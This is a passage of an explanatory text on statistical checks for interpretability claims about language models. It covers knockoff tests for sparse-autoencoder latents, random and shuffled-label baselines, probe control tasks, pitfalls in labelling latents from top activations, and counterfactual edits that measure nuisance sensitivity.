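SAE latents are often correlated with each other, so a latent can track a label only because it is correlated with another latent that does. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a statistical method that handles both this problem and the large number of tests. Enkhbayar tested latents from an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 texts from a set of movie reviews labelled positive or negative.

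The method gives every latent a "knockoff", a column of artificial scores with the same correlations to the other latents. The researcher generates the knockoffs without using the sentiment labels, so they add no information about sentiment. A logistic regression then predicts sentiment from the originals and knockoffs together. For latent $j$, the test statistic is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

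where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the original and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight of its knockoff. If a latent adds nothing about sentiment beyond the other latents, its original and its knockoff are interchangeable, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. The researcher selects every latent with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

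$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, a cutoff with 30 latents above $t$ and 4 below $-t$ fails, since $(1 + 4)/30$ is about 0.17. A higher cutoff with 20 above and 1 below passes, since $(1 + 1)/20$ is 0.1.

Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents, set $q$ to 0.1, and selected 129 of the 512 at a cutoff of 0.158. That cutoff passes only if at most 11 latents had values of −0.158 or less.

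The guarantee limits the share of false findings to 10% on average over repeated runs. It doesn't establish that at most 10% of these 129 are false, and the paper reports one run with one random seed. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that imitate the latents' real distribution. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a doubtful fit for scores that are often exactly zero.

The method controls false discoveries but not missed ones, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations. For example, two latents with nearly identical scores can split the weight between them and both miss the cutoff. A selected latent still has no label, and its selection shows only that it probably helps to predict sentiment in these reviews.

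### Random directions and shuffled labels

Besides reporting a p-value, researchers often repeat the measurement with a direction that should mean nothing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the researchers drew random directions at every layer of six models, and these directions separated test prompts from ordinary chats with an AUROC near 0.5. An average near 0.5 is partly guaranteed, because a random direction is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way, and AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 average to 0.5. The spread around the average is more informative. It was narrow in that study, but *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports 0.476 ± 0.102 for ten random directions at one layer. The trained probe reached 0.814 there, well outside this range, although the researchers had chosen that layer because it performed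 best on the same 120 items.

Comparing a direction with random ones is a weak test. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes that in $d$ dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of only $1/d$ with any fixed direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.016, so a random direction will usually miss almost everything of interest. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a harder test, drawing random directions that follow the covariance of the real activations and so tend to lie where the activations vary.

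Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe checks whether the fitting procedure can produce the result by itself. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies this check to two probes on brain recordings, with 100 shuffles each. A probe that separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people had an AUROC of 0.860, and no shuffle matched it. The p-value was 1/101, or 0.0099, the lowest that 100 shuffles can give. A probe that separated Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia had an AUROC of 0.670, but about nine shuffles did as well, so its p-value was 0.099. The researchers shuffled labels between participants, not between single recordings, because recordings from the same person, like tokens from the same text, are not separate observations.

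Shuffling the labels breaks their link to everything else, including nuisance variables. If correct answers were also shorter, a probe for length would beat the shuffled labels just as easily. Shuffled labels are therefore not enough to support the conclusion in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* that its probe detects correctness and not spurious structure.

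### Two earlier tests: TCAV and control tasks

The worry that meaningless data also yields a direction predates current work on language models. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, a method for image classifiers, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They built a vector for "striped" by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. For each zebra image, they computed whether a small step along this vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the step would raise that score, so 0.5 means no consistent effect.

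Training on random images instead of striped ones would still have produced a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images as the contrast each time, and kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its scores differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a later practice of comparing the concept's scores with those of vectors trained on two random sets, which is better because the random vectors' scores may not average exactly 0.5. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) argues that the t-test underestimates how much meaningless vectors vary, and replaces it with a test that uses shuffled labels.

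Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how many random examples the method needs. The variance of the vector falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples cut it to about a tenth. The TCAV score may still be unstable, because it counts only whether each effect is above zero, and an effect very close to zero can change sign from run to run. The repeated runs all use the same concept images, so they don't show how much the vector depends on which images were chosen.

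Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different risk, that a probe learns the task itself instead of reading it from the model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising words. They called the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity:

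| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have reached its score largely by memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task hardly resembles language, because the best possible model for it is a pure memoriser. That is a fair criticism of using selectivity to rank probes, but the control task is still useful for checking a particular high score, because it shows how much of that score the probe could have earned without any linguistic information.

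Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states, copied from a model's written reasoning, will recover a correct result. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a control task prevented six false claims. One probe had the correct colour of an object among its top ten guesses 82% of the time, but there were only about eight colours to choose from, and its control reached 88%.

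### Floors and ceilings

Even a score that beats every random baseline may only reflect what is obvious from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score one can reach from a simple part or description of the input, which the researcher has to specify. The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the full input. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom and reports the share of it that the probe recovers:

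$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies of one effect. Each study came with an estimate and its sampling variance, which measures the noise in that estimate. To weight the studies properly, the model also has to infer how much the true effects differ between studies, which nobody tells it. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total weight. The floor used the sampling variances alone, and because Garg had designed the data, both reference points could be computed exactly. The scores are values of $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a prediction explains:

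| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On the noisier data, the probe score dropped and the model's prediction error rose at least twelvefold. The highest achievable probe score also dropped, and the probe reached about the same share of it as before. Most of the drop in the probe's score therefore came from the data rather than from a worse representation in the model.

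Garg then computed floors for four well-known sets of language model probes, using mostly short character and word sequences from the text. Probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model's activations had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, and a classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-play written to reveal these attributes, so the probe scores don't settle whether the model represents them. Probes for whether a statement is true did much better relative to their floor. Garg's text classifier, trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, was at chance (0.49), while the published probes reached 0.97.

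The result depends on the choice of floor, and a weak floor makes the probe look better than it is. For the language models, Garg also had to set the ceilings to 1 because nobody can compute them. For latent 20,417, a sensible floor would be a classifier that uses only word counts. If counts of words like "refund" and "charged" already separate the complaints with an AUROC of 0.95, the latent's 0.81 is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

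### Forecasting with an unnamed score

An unnamed score can also help predict what happens next. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They ran it 50 times on each of ten simulated household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove, and 51.6% of the 500 attempts succeeded. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the model's activations, averaged each latent over the latest 40 time steps, and fitted a logistic regression to predict failure. On 95 attempts held out from fitting the regression, the AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the raw activations.

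A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states and ran four continuations from each to find the point after which every continuation failed. Before that point, the predictor's AUROC was 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79). At one alarm threshold, it caught 55% of failures in time, with a median of 160 steps to spare, and raised false alarms on 25% of successful attempts.

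This is good evidence that the forecast works on new attempts at the same ten tasks, but it is less clear what information the forecast uses. Success rates range from 12% to 80% across the tasks, and the study's only baseline always predicts the more common outcome at each time step. Ranking all 500 attempts only by their task's success rate gives an AUROC of about 0.70. Much of the predictor's success may therefore come from recognising the task, though the comparison is rough because the study's figures count time steps rather than whole attempts.

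The same doubt applies to single latents. Rogers and colleagues ranked the attempts by each latent's peak activity and looked at the top 30. For latent 480, 29 of the 30 failed, and they came from four different tasks. Latent 467 also had 29 failures, but all 30 attempts were at the moka pot task, where 88% of attempts fail. A random 30 of that task's 50 attempts would include about 26 failures on average, and 29 or more about 3% of the time. In a search through 2,048 latents, a few could easily reach 29 just by responding to moka pots.

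To find out what the latents encode, Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe video clips in which a latent's activity rose, then tested whether the descriptions predicted activity in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, against 0.58 for descriptions swapped between latents. The quality of individual descriptions varied. For latent 480, they mentioned a stalled approach to a moka pot in two tasks, but in a third they mentioned a mug moving towards an open microwave, which is ordinary progress. Rogers and colleagues treat each description as a hypothesis. The failure alarm doesn't depend on the descriptions, but without a correct one, nobody can predict whether the alarm will still work on a new task.

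## Naming a direction from the texts that activate it most

Most labels for SAE latents come about much as they did in Rogers and colleagues' robot study, but from texts instead of video clips.

### From high scores to a label

To label latent 20,417, a researcher runs a large collection of text through the model and the SAE and saves the passages with the highest scores, marking the tokens where the latent was active. Suppose the top passages are a demand for a refund, a tenant's fourth letter to a landlord and a one-star hotel review. A person or a language model reads them and writes "angry complaints". So far the label only summarises passages that its writer has already seen, so the next step is to check whether it predicts scores on other texts. (Some researchers start instead from what a latent does to the model's output.)

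Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used a typical version of this procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). For each latent, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the highest-scoring passages and asked for a short description. They then built a test set of 50 passages that activated the latent at varying strengths and 50 random passages that did not. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini used the description to guess which passages activated the latent. The description's score is the share of correct guesses, so 0.5 is chance.

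Researchers call this test detection. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the scoring model judges whether the latent is active on those tokens. This checks whether the label picks out the right words and not just the right topic. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used both tests and a third that involves no guessing. The third test converts the label and the passages into vectors and measures, as an AUROC, whether activating passages lie closer to the label than other passages do.

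None of these tests measures how strongly the latent is active, so a label can pass all of them even if an activation of 4 doesn't indicate more of anything than an activation of 1. In an older method, simulation, a language model predicts the activation strength at each token. However, Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, note that simulation is expensive and needs a fairly large model to give meaningful results.

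The choice of non-activating passages matters too. If they are random, most will be things like recipes, news reports and computer code. The label "complaints" would then do about as well as "angry complaints" or "complaints about billing", because hardly any random passage is a calm complaint or a complaint about a late parcel.

People labelling a direction should read the passages before they see a machine-written label. One of the three experts who tried the DECODE system read the labels first and later reversed three of their own judgments, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring on the label.

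### Why the highest scores can mislead

Top passages can suggest a convincing label that is wrong. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in an earlier language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Single neurons and linear combinations of neurons each seemed to encode one simple concept. But the concepts that a neuron seemed to encode in different datasets were entirely unrelated, according to the summary in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023). Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to common text collections, which cover only a small part of the range of possible sentences.

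The label a researcher gives a direction can depend on which collection of texts they search. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the first entry of the activation vector grows with mentions of refunds and the second with mentions of lawyers. In a shop's inbox, hardly anyone mentions lawyers, so the top messages have vectors like (5, 0) and score 3.0. In a collection of letters about tenancy disputes, hardly anyone mentions refunds, so the top letters have vectors like (0, 4) and score 3.2. A researcher using the inbox would label the direction "refunds", and one using the letters would label it "lawyers". Each label would pass a test on more texts from the same collection.

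Even within one collection, the strongest activations may differ from the rest. Paulo and Belrose divided each latent's activations into ten groups by strength. They showed a language model five passages that all activated the same latent, four from one group and one from another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. With four passages from the strongest group and one from the weakest, the model was right 51% of the time, so weak activations often look different from strong ones. With four weak passages and one strong one, it was right only about 13% of the time, presumably because the strong passage is the clearest example of the pattern and so doesn't look out of place.

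If a latent measured only the amount of one concept, both versions of the task should be about equally hard. Paulo and Belrose think some latents probably work this way, but they saw no clear evidence of it. If latent 20,417 can reach 40, the complaints that scored 1 and 4 are both near the bottom of its range, and a label written from passages that score 35 to 40 may therefore not apply to them. One remedy is to write the label from passages across the whole range. Kim and colleagues did this for one of their three labelling models, drawing five passages from each of four strength bands.

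### Coffee latents that respond to coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked machine-written labels by hand. They used the language model Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs with about 32,000 latents at each of its 32 layers. Latent 9463 at layer 18 has the label "mentions of coffee and related terms", and much of its behaviour fits that label. It was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations. Its scores rose steadily across four groups of sentences, from unrelated sentences about physics to sentences about cappuccino. But it was not active on "ristretto", "crema" and "portafilter".

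Other labels were less accurate. A latent at layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin", so the passages used to label the latent probably all mentioned coffee, and nothing in them would have shown that it was responding to the letters. A latent whose label mentions drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself. Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on a photographer's exposure settings.

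Labels can also suggest distinctions that the latents don't make. Five latents at layer 18 have labels related to coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label and tested every list on all five latents, rescaling the scores so that latents with different ranges could be compared. Only two of the five lists activated their own latent most, though all five should have if the labels captured real differences. A claim that a text contains "more café culture" could therefore depend on which of several similar latents the researcher looked at.

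For some latents, the highest score does not depend on the text. A latent labelled as being about monetary values reached 156 on the marker that the software places before every text. Because the marker comes first, its activation vector is always the same, so a researcher who takes the maximum over all tokens would get 156 for any text.

Ronge and colleagues say that their hand-picked examples are not representative. They also found labels that held up well, including one for expressions of regret and sadness. Their results show that these failures exist in widely used SAEs, but not how common they are.

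### Similar texts that leave a latent inactive

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the rate of one of these failures, in which a latent stays inactive on texts that closely resemble the ones that activate it. For each latent, they collected 15 activating passages and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

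The writing model received only the passages, without a label, so a bad label cannot explain low sensitivity. When Tian and colleagues added machine-written labels to the prompt in early tests, the new passages were less likely to activate the latent. They think the labels were sometimes too general.

They applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or less. To check whether the new passages were at fault, human raters compared 62 that had failed to activate their latent with passages that did activate it. The raters found 79% indistinguishable from the real ones, compared with 83% for genuine activating passages mixed in as a check.

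Most well-labelled latents responded to similar texts, but the test probably favoured simple latents. Tian and colleagues could use only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled, because the rest were active too rarely or stopped responding when the passages were shortened to about 20 tokens. The label score is also a weak predictor of which latents will fail, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

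### Feature absorption

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a latent seems to track a concept but stays inactive on some instances of it, where a different latent is active instead. Kim and colleagues describe a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". Another latent was active only on "state". Each label fitted its own latent, and an expert noticed the gap only by reading both latents' passages side by side.

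Absorption results from the way SAEs are trained. Suppose that every text about algebra has an activation vector with strength 1 along a "maths" direction and strength 1 along an "algebra" direction, where both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to rebuild the vector, and their scores add up to 2. If the algebra latent's direction instead points halfway between the two, that latent can rebuild the same vector alone, with a score of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises the sum of the scores, so it favours the solution with the lower total. The maths latent then stays active on geometry and statistics but not on algebra.

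In this example, an algebra text and a geometry text both have a dot product of 1 with the maths direction, but the algebra text scores 0 on the maths latent and the geometry text scores 1. The difference comes entirely from the SAE, but a researcher comparing the two scores might conclude that only the geometry text is about maths.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in latents for the first letter of a word and found more of it in wider SAEs and in those that use fewer latents at a time. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. A wider SAE can offer more specific labels, but a zero on any one of its latents is weaker evidence that the concept is missing.

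### The same sentence in another script

Labels rarely mention the language of the texts they are based on. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether labels hold in other languages, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts between the two scripts without changing the words.

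Karne selected latents of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "political leaders". The test was how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
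| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian 30.1% of the time on average over the two scripts, about four times as often as reworded English. Part of this gap arises because the latents were selected for being active on the English original. That selection doesn't bias the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, because it used neither. The latents missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, although the meaning was identical. Karne suggests that latents work best on the kinds of text most common in a model's training data, which would fit the small share of Serbian on the web.

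Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence and did not check whether a related latent was active instead. A miss therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to represent the content. But a shop that receives complaints in several languages couldn't assume that a lower score on a Serbian complaint meant less anger.

### What a high label score is worth

A label that predicts activations well may not describe anything the model uses. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, every latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. Labels for these latents scored 0.87 on average, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. Each average comes from a single run with 200 latents, so the difference may be partly noise.

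This baseline is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of the direction's squared length free to change, and the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, was trained without restriction. Labels describe when a latent is active, so it isn't very surprising that they still fitted. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random values instead, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7.

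Still, the result undermines the common assumption that an SAE with good label scores has found the model's own features. Similarly, in tests on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features when some were much more common than others, as in real text, even though these SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance. A label score of 0.9 shows that a latent's activations follow a pattern someone can describe, but not that the latent's direction matches a feature of the model.

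Filtering by label scores can also accept latents with no clear pattern. Kim and colleagues built a reference set of 233 latents, which one of them classified with help from a language model. A rule based only on automatic scores accepted 58% of the latents whose activating passages had nothing coherent in common. But the rule accepted average label scores above 0.35, which is lower than the 0.5 that guessing gives, so the 58% is a poor guide to what a stricter cutoff would accept.

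### From activation to concept

Even if latent 20,417 is active on most angry texts, it doesn't follow that a text that activates it is probably angry. Neuroscientists call this step reverse inference. *Segregation of the human medial prefrontal cortex in social cognition* defines forward inference as going from a known mental process to the probability of activity in a brain region, and reverse inference as going from the activity to the probability of the process.

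Early studies found that the anterior cingulate cortex responds to cognitive conflict, and many later papers mistakenly took activity there as a sign of conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts that mental or physical effort also activates the region when there is no conflict. Russ Poldrack's influential 2006 critique of this kind of reasoning, called reverse inference, convinced some researchers that it is never valid, a view the same paper considers too pessimistic.

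Whether it works depends on three numbers, which *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* combines using Bayes' theorem. For a latent, the formula is

$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept}) \, P(\text{concept})}{P(\text{active})}$$

Suppose the latent is active on 90% of angry texts and 2% of all others, and that 1% of texts are angry. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are angry, and 90 of these activate the latent. It is also active on 198 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 288 activating texts, or about 31%, are angry.

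A high score can be much better evidence than activation alone. If 50% of angry texts score above 4, but only 0.1% of the others do, that is 50 angry texts and about 10 others, so about 83% of the texts above 4 are angry. This is another reason top passages make a label look better than it is. In a detection test that used a random sample of all activating passages, the label "anger" would get only about 0.66, even if the scoring model recognised anger perfectly. If the activating passages all scored above 4, the same label would get about 0.92.

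The share of activating messages that are angry also depends on the setting. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out that in brain studies, the prior probability of a mental process depends on the task. In an inbox where 30% of messages are angry, if the latent still activated on 90% of angry messages and 2% of the others, 95% of the messages that activated it would be angry. However, the 2% would probably be higher, because a calm complaint is much more like an angry one than a recipe is. If the latent were active on 20% of calm complaints, only 66% of the activating messages would be angry. A researcher therefore has to measure both activation rates on the kind of text that the claim is about.

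The formula also shows that activation is almost no evidence for a concept when the latent is active on nearly every token. Ronge and colleagues found a latent labeled as being about climate change that was active on 97% of all tokens. Dividing by 0.97 raises the probability of the concept by at most about 3% of its original value, so a token that activates this latent is hardly more likely than any other to be about climate change.

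### Consistent latents without a label

Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if a person can tell activating texts from non-activating ones, whether or not the person can explain how. Unlike everything so far, this definition doesn't assume that a latent needs a label. They argue that a latent could have a clear pattern that is hard to express in a sentence, and that a low label score could mean either a messy latent or a badly written label.

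In Paulo and Belrose's test, a reader sees five short passages, four that activate a latent and one intruder that activates only other latents, and tries to pick out the intruder. The activating tokens are highlighted, and the intruder has random tokens highlighted so that it doesn't stand out. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the groups with the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven.

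Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores for individual latents correlated at 0.83 with the human scores. Language models could therefore run the test on many more latents than people can. The human results would be stronger if the two readers hadn't designed the test, although they agreed closely on a smaller set of 40 latents.

The test is a good way to find latents that respond consistently, and a bad description doesn't count against a latent. But it can't support a claim like "more anger on B", because it doesn't identify the pattern readers are using. The "coff" latent would probably pass easily. Readers would see four passages about coffee and one about something else, and would choose correctly without learning that the latent also responds to coffins.

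## Testing a name by editing the input

A researcher may suspect that the latent labelled "references to coffee" responds only to the letters "coff". To test this, they can replace "coffee" with "coffin" in a sentence and run both versions through the model. Two texts that differ in one property are called a minimal pair. If everything else is the same, the edit caused any change in the latent's activation. Anthropic's comparison of drug doses also has this form, since only the dose changes.

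*CEBaB* (2022), a collection of edited restaurant reviews, contains pairs such as "The food was average, but the service was terrible" and the same sentence with "average" changed to "above average". The words about service are identical, so a score for service should not change. People rewrote each review to follow instructions such as changing the food evaluation from negative to positive, which expanded the collection from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts, according to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022). Even when an edit adds only one word, people can disagree about how to label the original. Of five people who labelled the original sentence above, three rated its food as negative, one as positive and one as unknown. All five rated the food in the edited version as positive.

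### Three kinds of edit

Suppose someone has labelled latent 20,417 "anger". To test the label, a researcher needs edits to the named concept (the target), edits to a nuisance, and placebo edits that change neither:

| Edit | Example | If the label is right | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Make a calm complaint angry, with the same facts | The score rises | The label is wrong, or the latent misses this kind of anger |
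| Nuisance | Replace the double charge with a late parcel, in the same tone | The score hardly moves | The score mixes anger with topic |
| Placebo | Replace "parcel" with "package" | The score hardly moves | The score responds to rewording in general |

The placebo edits show how large a change in the score has to be to count as evidence. If swapping synonyms typically moves the score by 0.3, a change of 0.3 after a nuisance edit is no evidence that the topic matters. Ideally, the placebo edits alter about as many words as the other edits.

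Psychologists who validate questionnaires call it convergent evidence when a score changes with the concept it is meant to measure, and discriminant evidence when the score stays the same as a different but related concept changes. A label needs both, because a latent that responds to any strong emotion would pass the target test for anger, and a latent that always scores 5 would pass every nuisance test.

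### Equally accurate probes can differ in what moves them

The earlier example of a service score with half the food value mixed in is one case of a general argument by Klein. Let $T$ be 1 for good service and 0 for bad, let $N$ be the same for food, and compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N \quad (0 < \alpha < 1)$$

As in that example, both scores have an AUROC of 1. But an edit that flips only $N$ leaves $s_1$ unchanged and changes $s_2$ by $\alpha$.

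Klein's measure of nuisance sensitivity, $\text{CF}_N$, is based on such edits:

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in the score when an edit flips only } N}{\text{average score when } T = 1 \text{, minus average score when } T = 0}$$

A change counts as positive if it goes the way the training data would suggest, such as a higher service score after the food improves. The averages in the denominator come from texts in which $T$ and $N$ are uncorrelated. For $s_2$ the denominator is then 1, and $\text{CF}_N$ equals $\alpha$. If food and service agreed in 90% of those texts, part of the denominator would be due to food. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the denominator would be 1.4, and $\text{CF}_N$ would be 0.36 instead of 0.5.

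Klein applied this to four settings:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Nuisance edits | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | Good or bad service | Good or bad food | 210 | 41% |
| Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation ("not", "never") | 1,427 | 58% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person ("I", "my") | 1,083 | 68% |

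People had written the restaurant edits. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the others, for example removing a negation by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language models then judged every pair without being told which text was the original or which property was supposed to change. Klein kept a pair only if both judges found that the target was the same, the edited text was still fluent and nothing else important had changed. Both judges also had to find that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews. For those, Klein used a word list to check for that change, and the judges had to find the opinion equally strong.

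Klein could check this filter against human labels for the restaurant reviews. By those labels, 94% of the accepted pairs were correct, compared with 83% of all the pairs judged. The filter also rejected half of the correct pairs, so the accepted ones may not be typical.

Klein built probes for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model and setting had 70 standard probes, made up of ten variants of difference of means, logistic regression and a related method at each of seven layers. The table below covers probes trained on texts in which target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time. It includes only probes statistically as accurate as the best one, meaning the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC lay within 0.01 of zero.

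| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen / Gemma | $\text{CF}_N$, Qwen | $\text{CF}_N$, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.966 / 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Opinion, negation | 0.992 / 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Opinion, first person | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

In the biographies, almost every probe was close to perfect, but changing the pronouns, first name and other gendered words moved some occupation scores by 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Placebo edits had a median effect of only 0.01 to 0.06.

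The restaurant figures are the least certain because they are based on 86 accepted pairs, and only 9 of the 70 Qwen probes and 8 of the Gemma probes were as accurate as the best. The size of the effect also depends on the filter. When all 210 edits are included, some probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC had a $\text{CF}_N$ above 1, although the ranking of the probes stayed much the same.

Accuracy was little help in finding the less sensitive probes. The rank correlation between AUROC and $\text{CF}_N$ ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across models and settings, so more accurate probes were sometimes less sensitive to the nuisance and sometimes more. Target edits didn't help either. All the service probes with nearly the best accuracy responded strongly to edits of the service, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, which is good convergent evidence. But their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89,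 so the discriminant evidence was very poor for some of them.

### How food gets into a service probe

Most of the systematic effect disappeared when Klein trained the probes on texts in which target and nuisance were uncorrelated. A simple model explains why. Suppose that good service adds a vector $u$ to a review's activation vector and good food adds a vector $v$, both of length 1 and at right angles. If food and service agree in a share $\rho$ of the training reviews, then a share $\rho$ of the reviews with good service also have good food, and so do a share $1 - \rho$ of those with bad service. The difference of means is therefore

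$$(u + \rho v) - (1 - \rho) v = u + (2\rho - 1) v$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, this is $u + 0.8v$. A service edit moves the score by 1 and a food edit moves it by 0.8, so $\text{CF}_N$ is 0.8. With $\rho = 0.5$, the food term is zero. Klein simulated a noisy version of this model, and every standard type of probe had a $\text{CF}_N$ of about 0.75 at 90% agreement and about 0 at 50%.

The real probes behaved similarly. With uncorrelated training texts, $\text{CF}_N$ was within 0.08 of zero for the most accurate probes in the biographies and both Amazon settings. In the restaurant reviews, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 on Qwen. Klein links what remained to interference, because the directions for service and food overlapped heavily, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83.

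The average change can be near zero even when individual texts change a lot. For the Qwen service probes, the median $\text{CF}_N$ after uncorrelated training was 0.07, but the median size of the changes, ignoring their sign, was 0.25. Some food edits raised the service score and others lowered it, and these changes cancel in an average over many texts but not when someone compares just two reviews.

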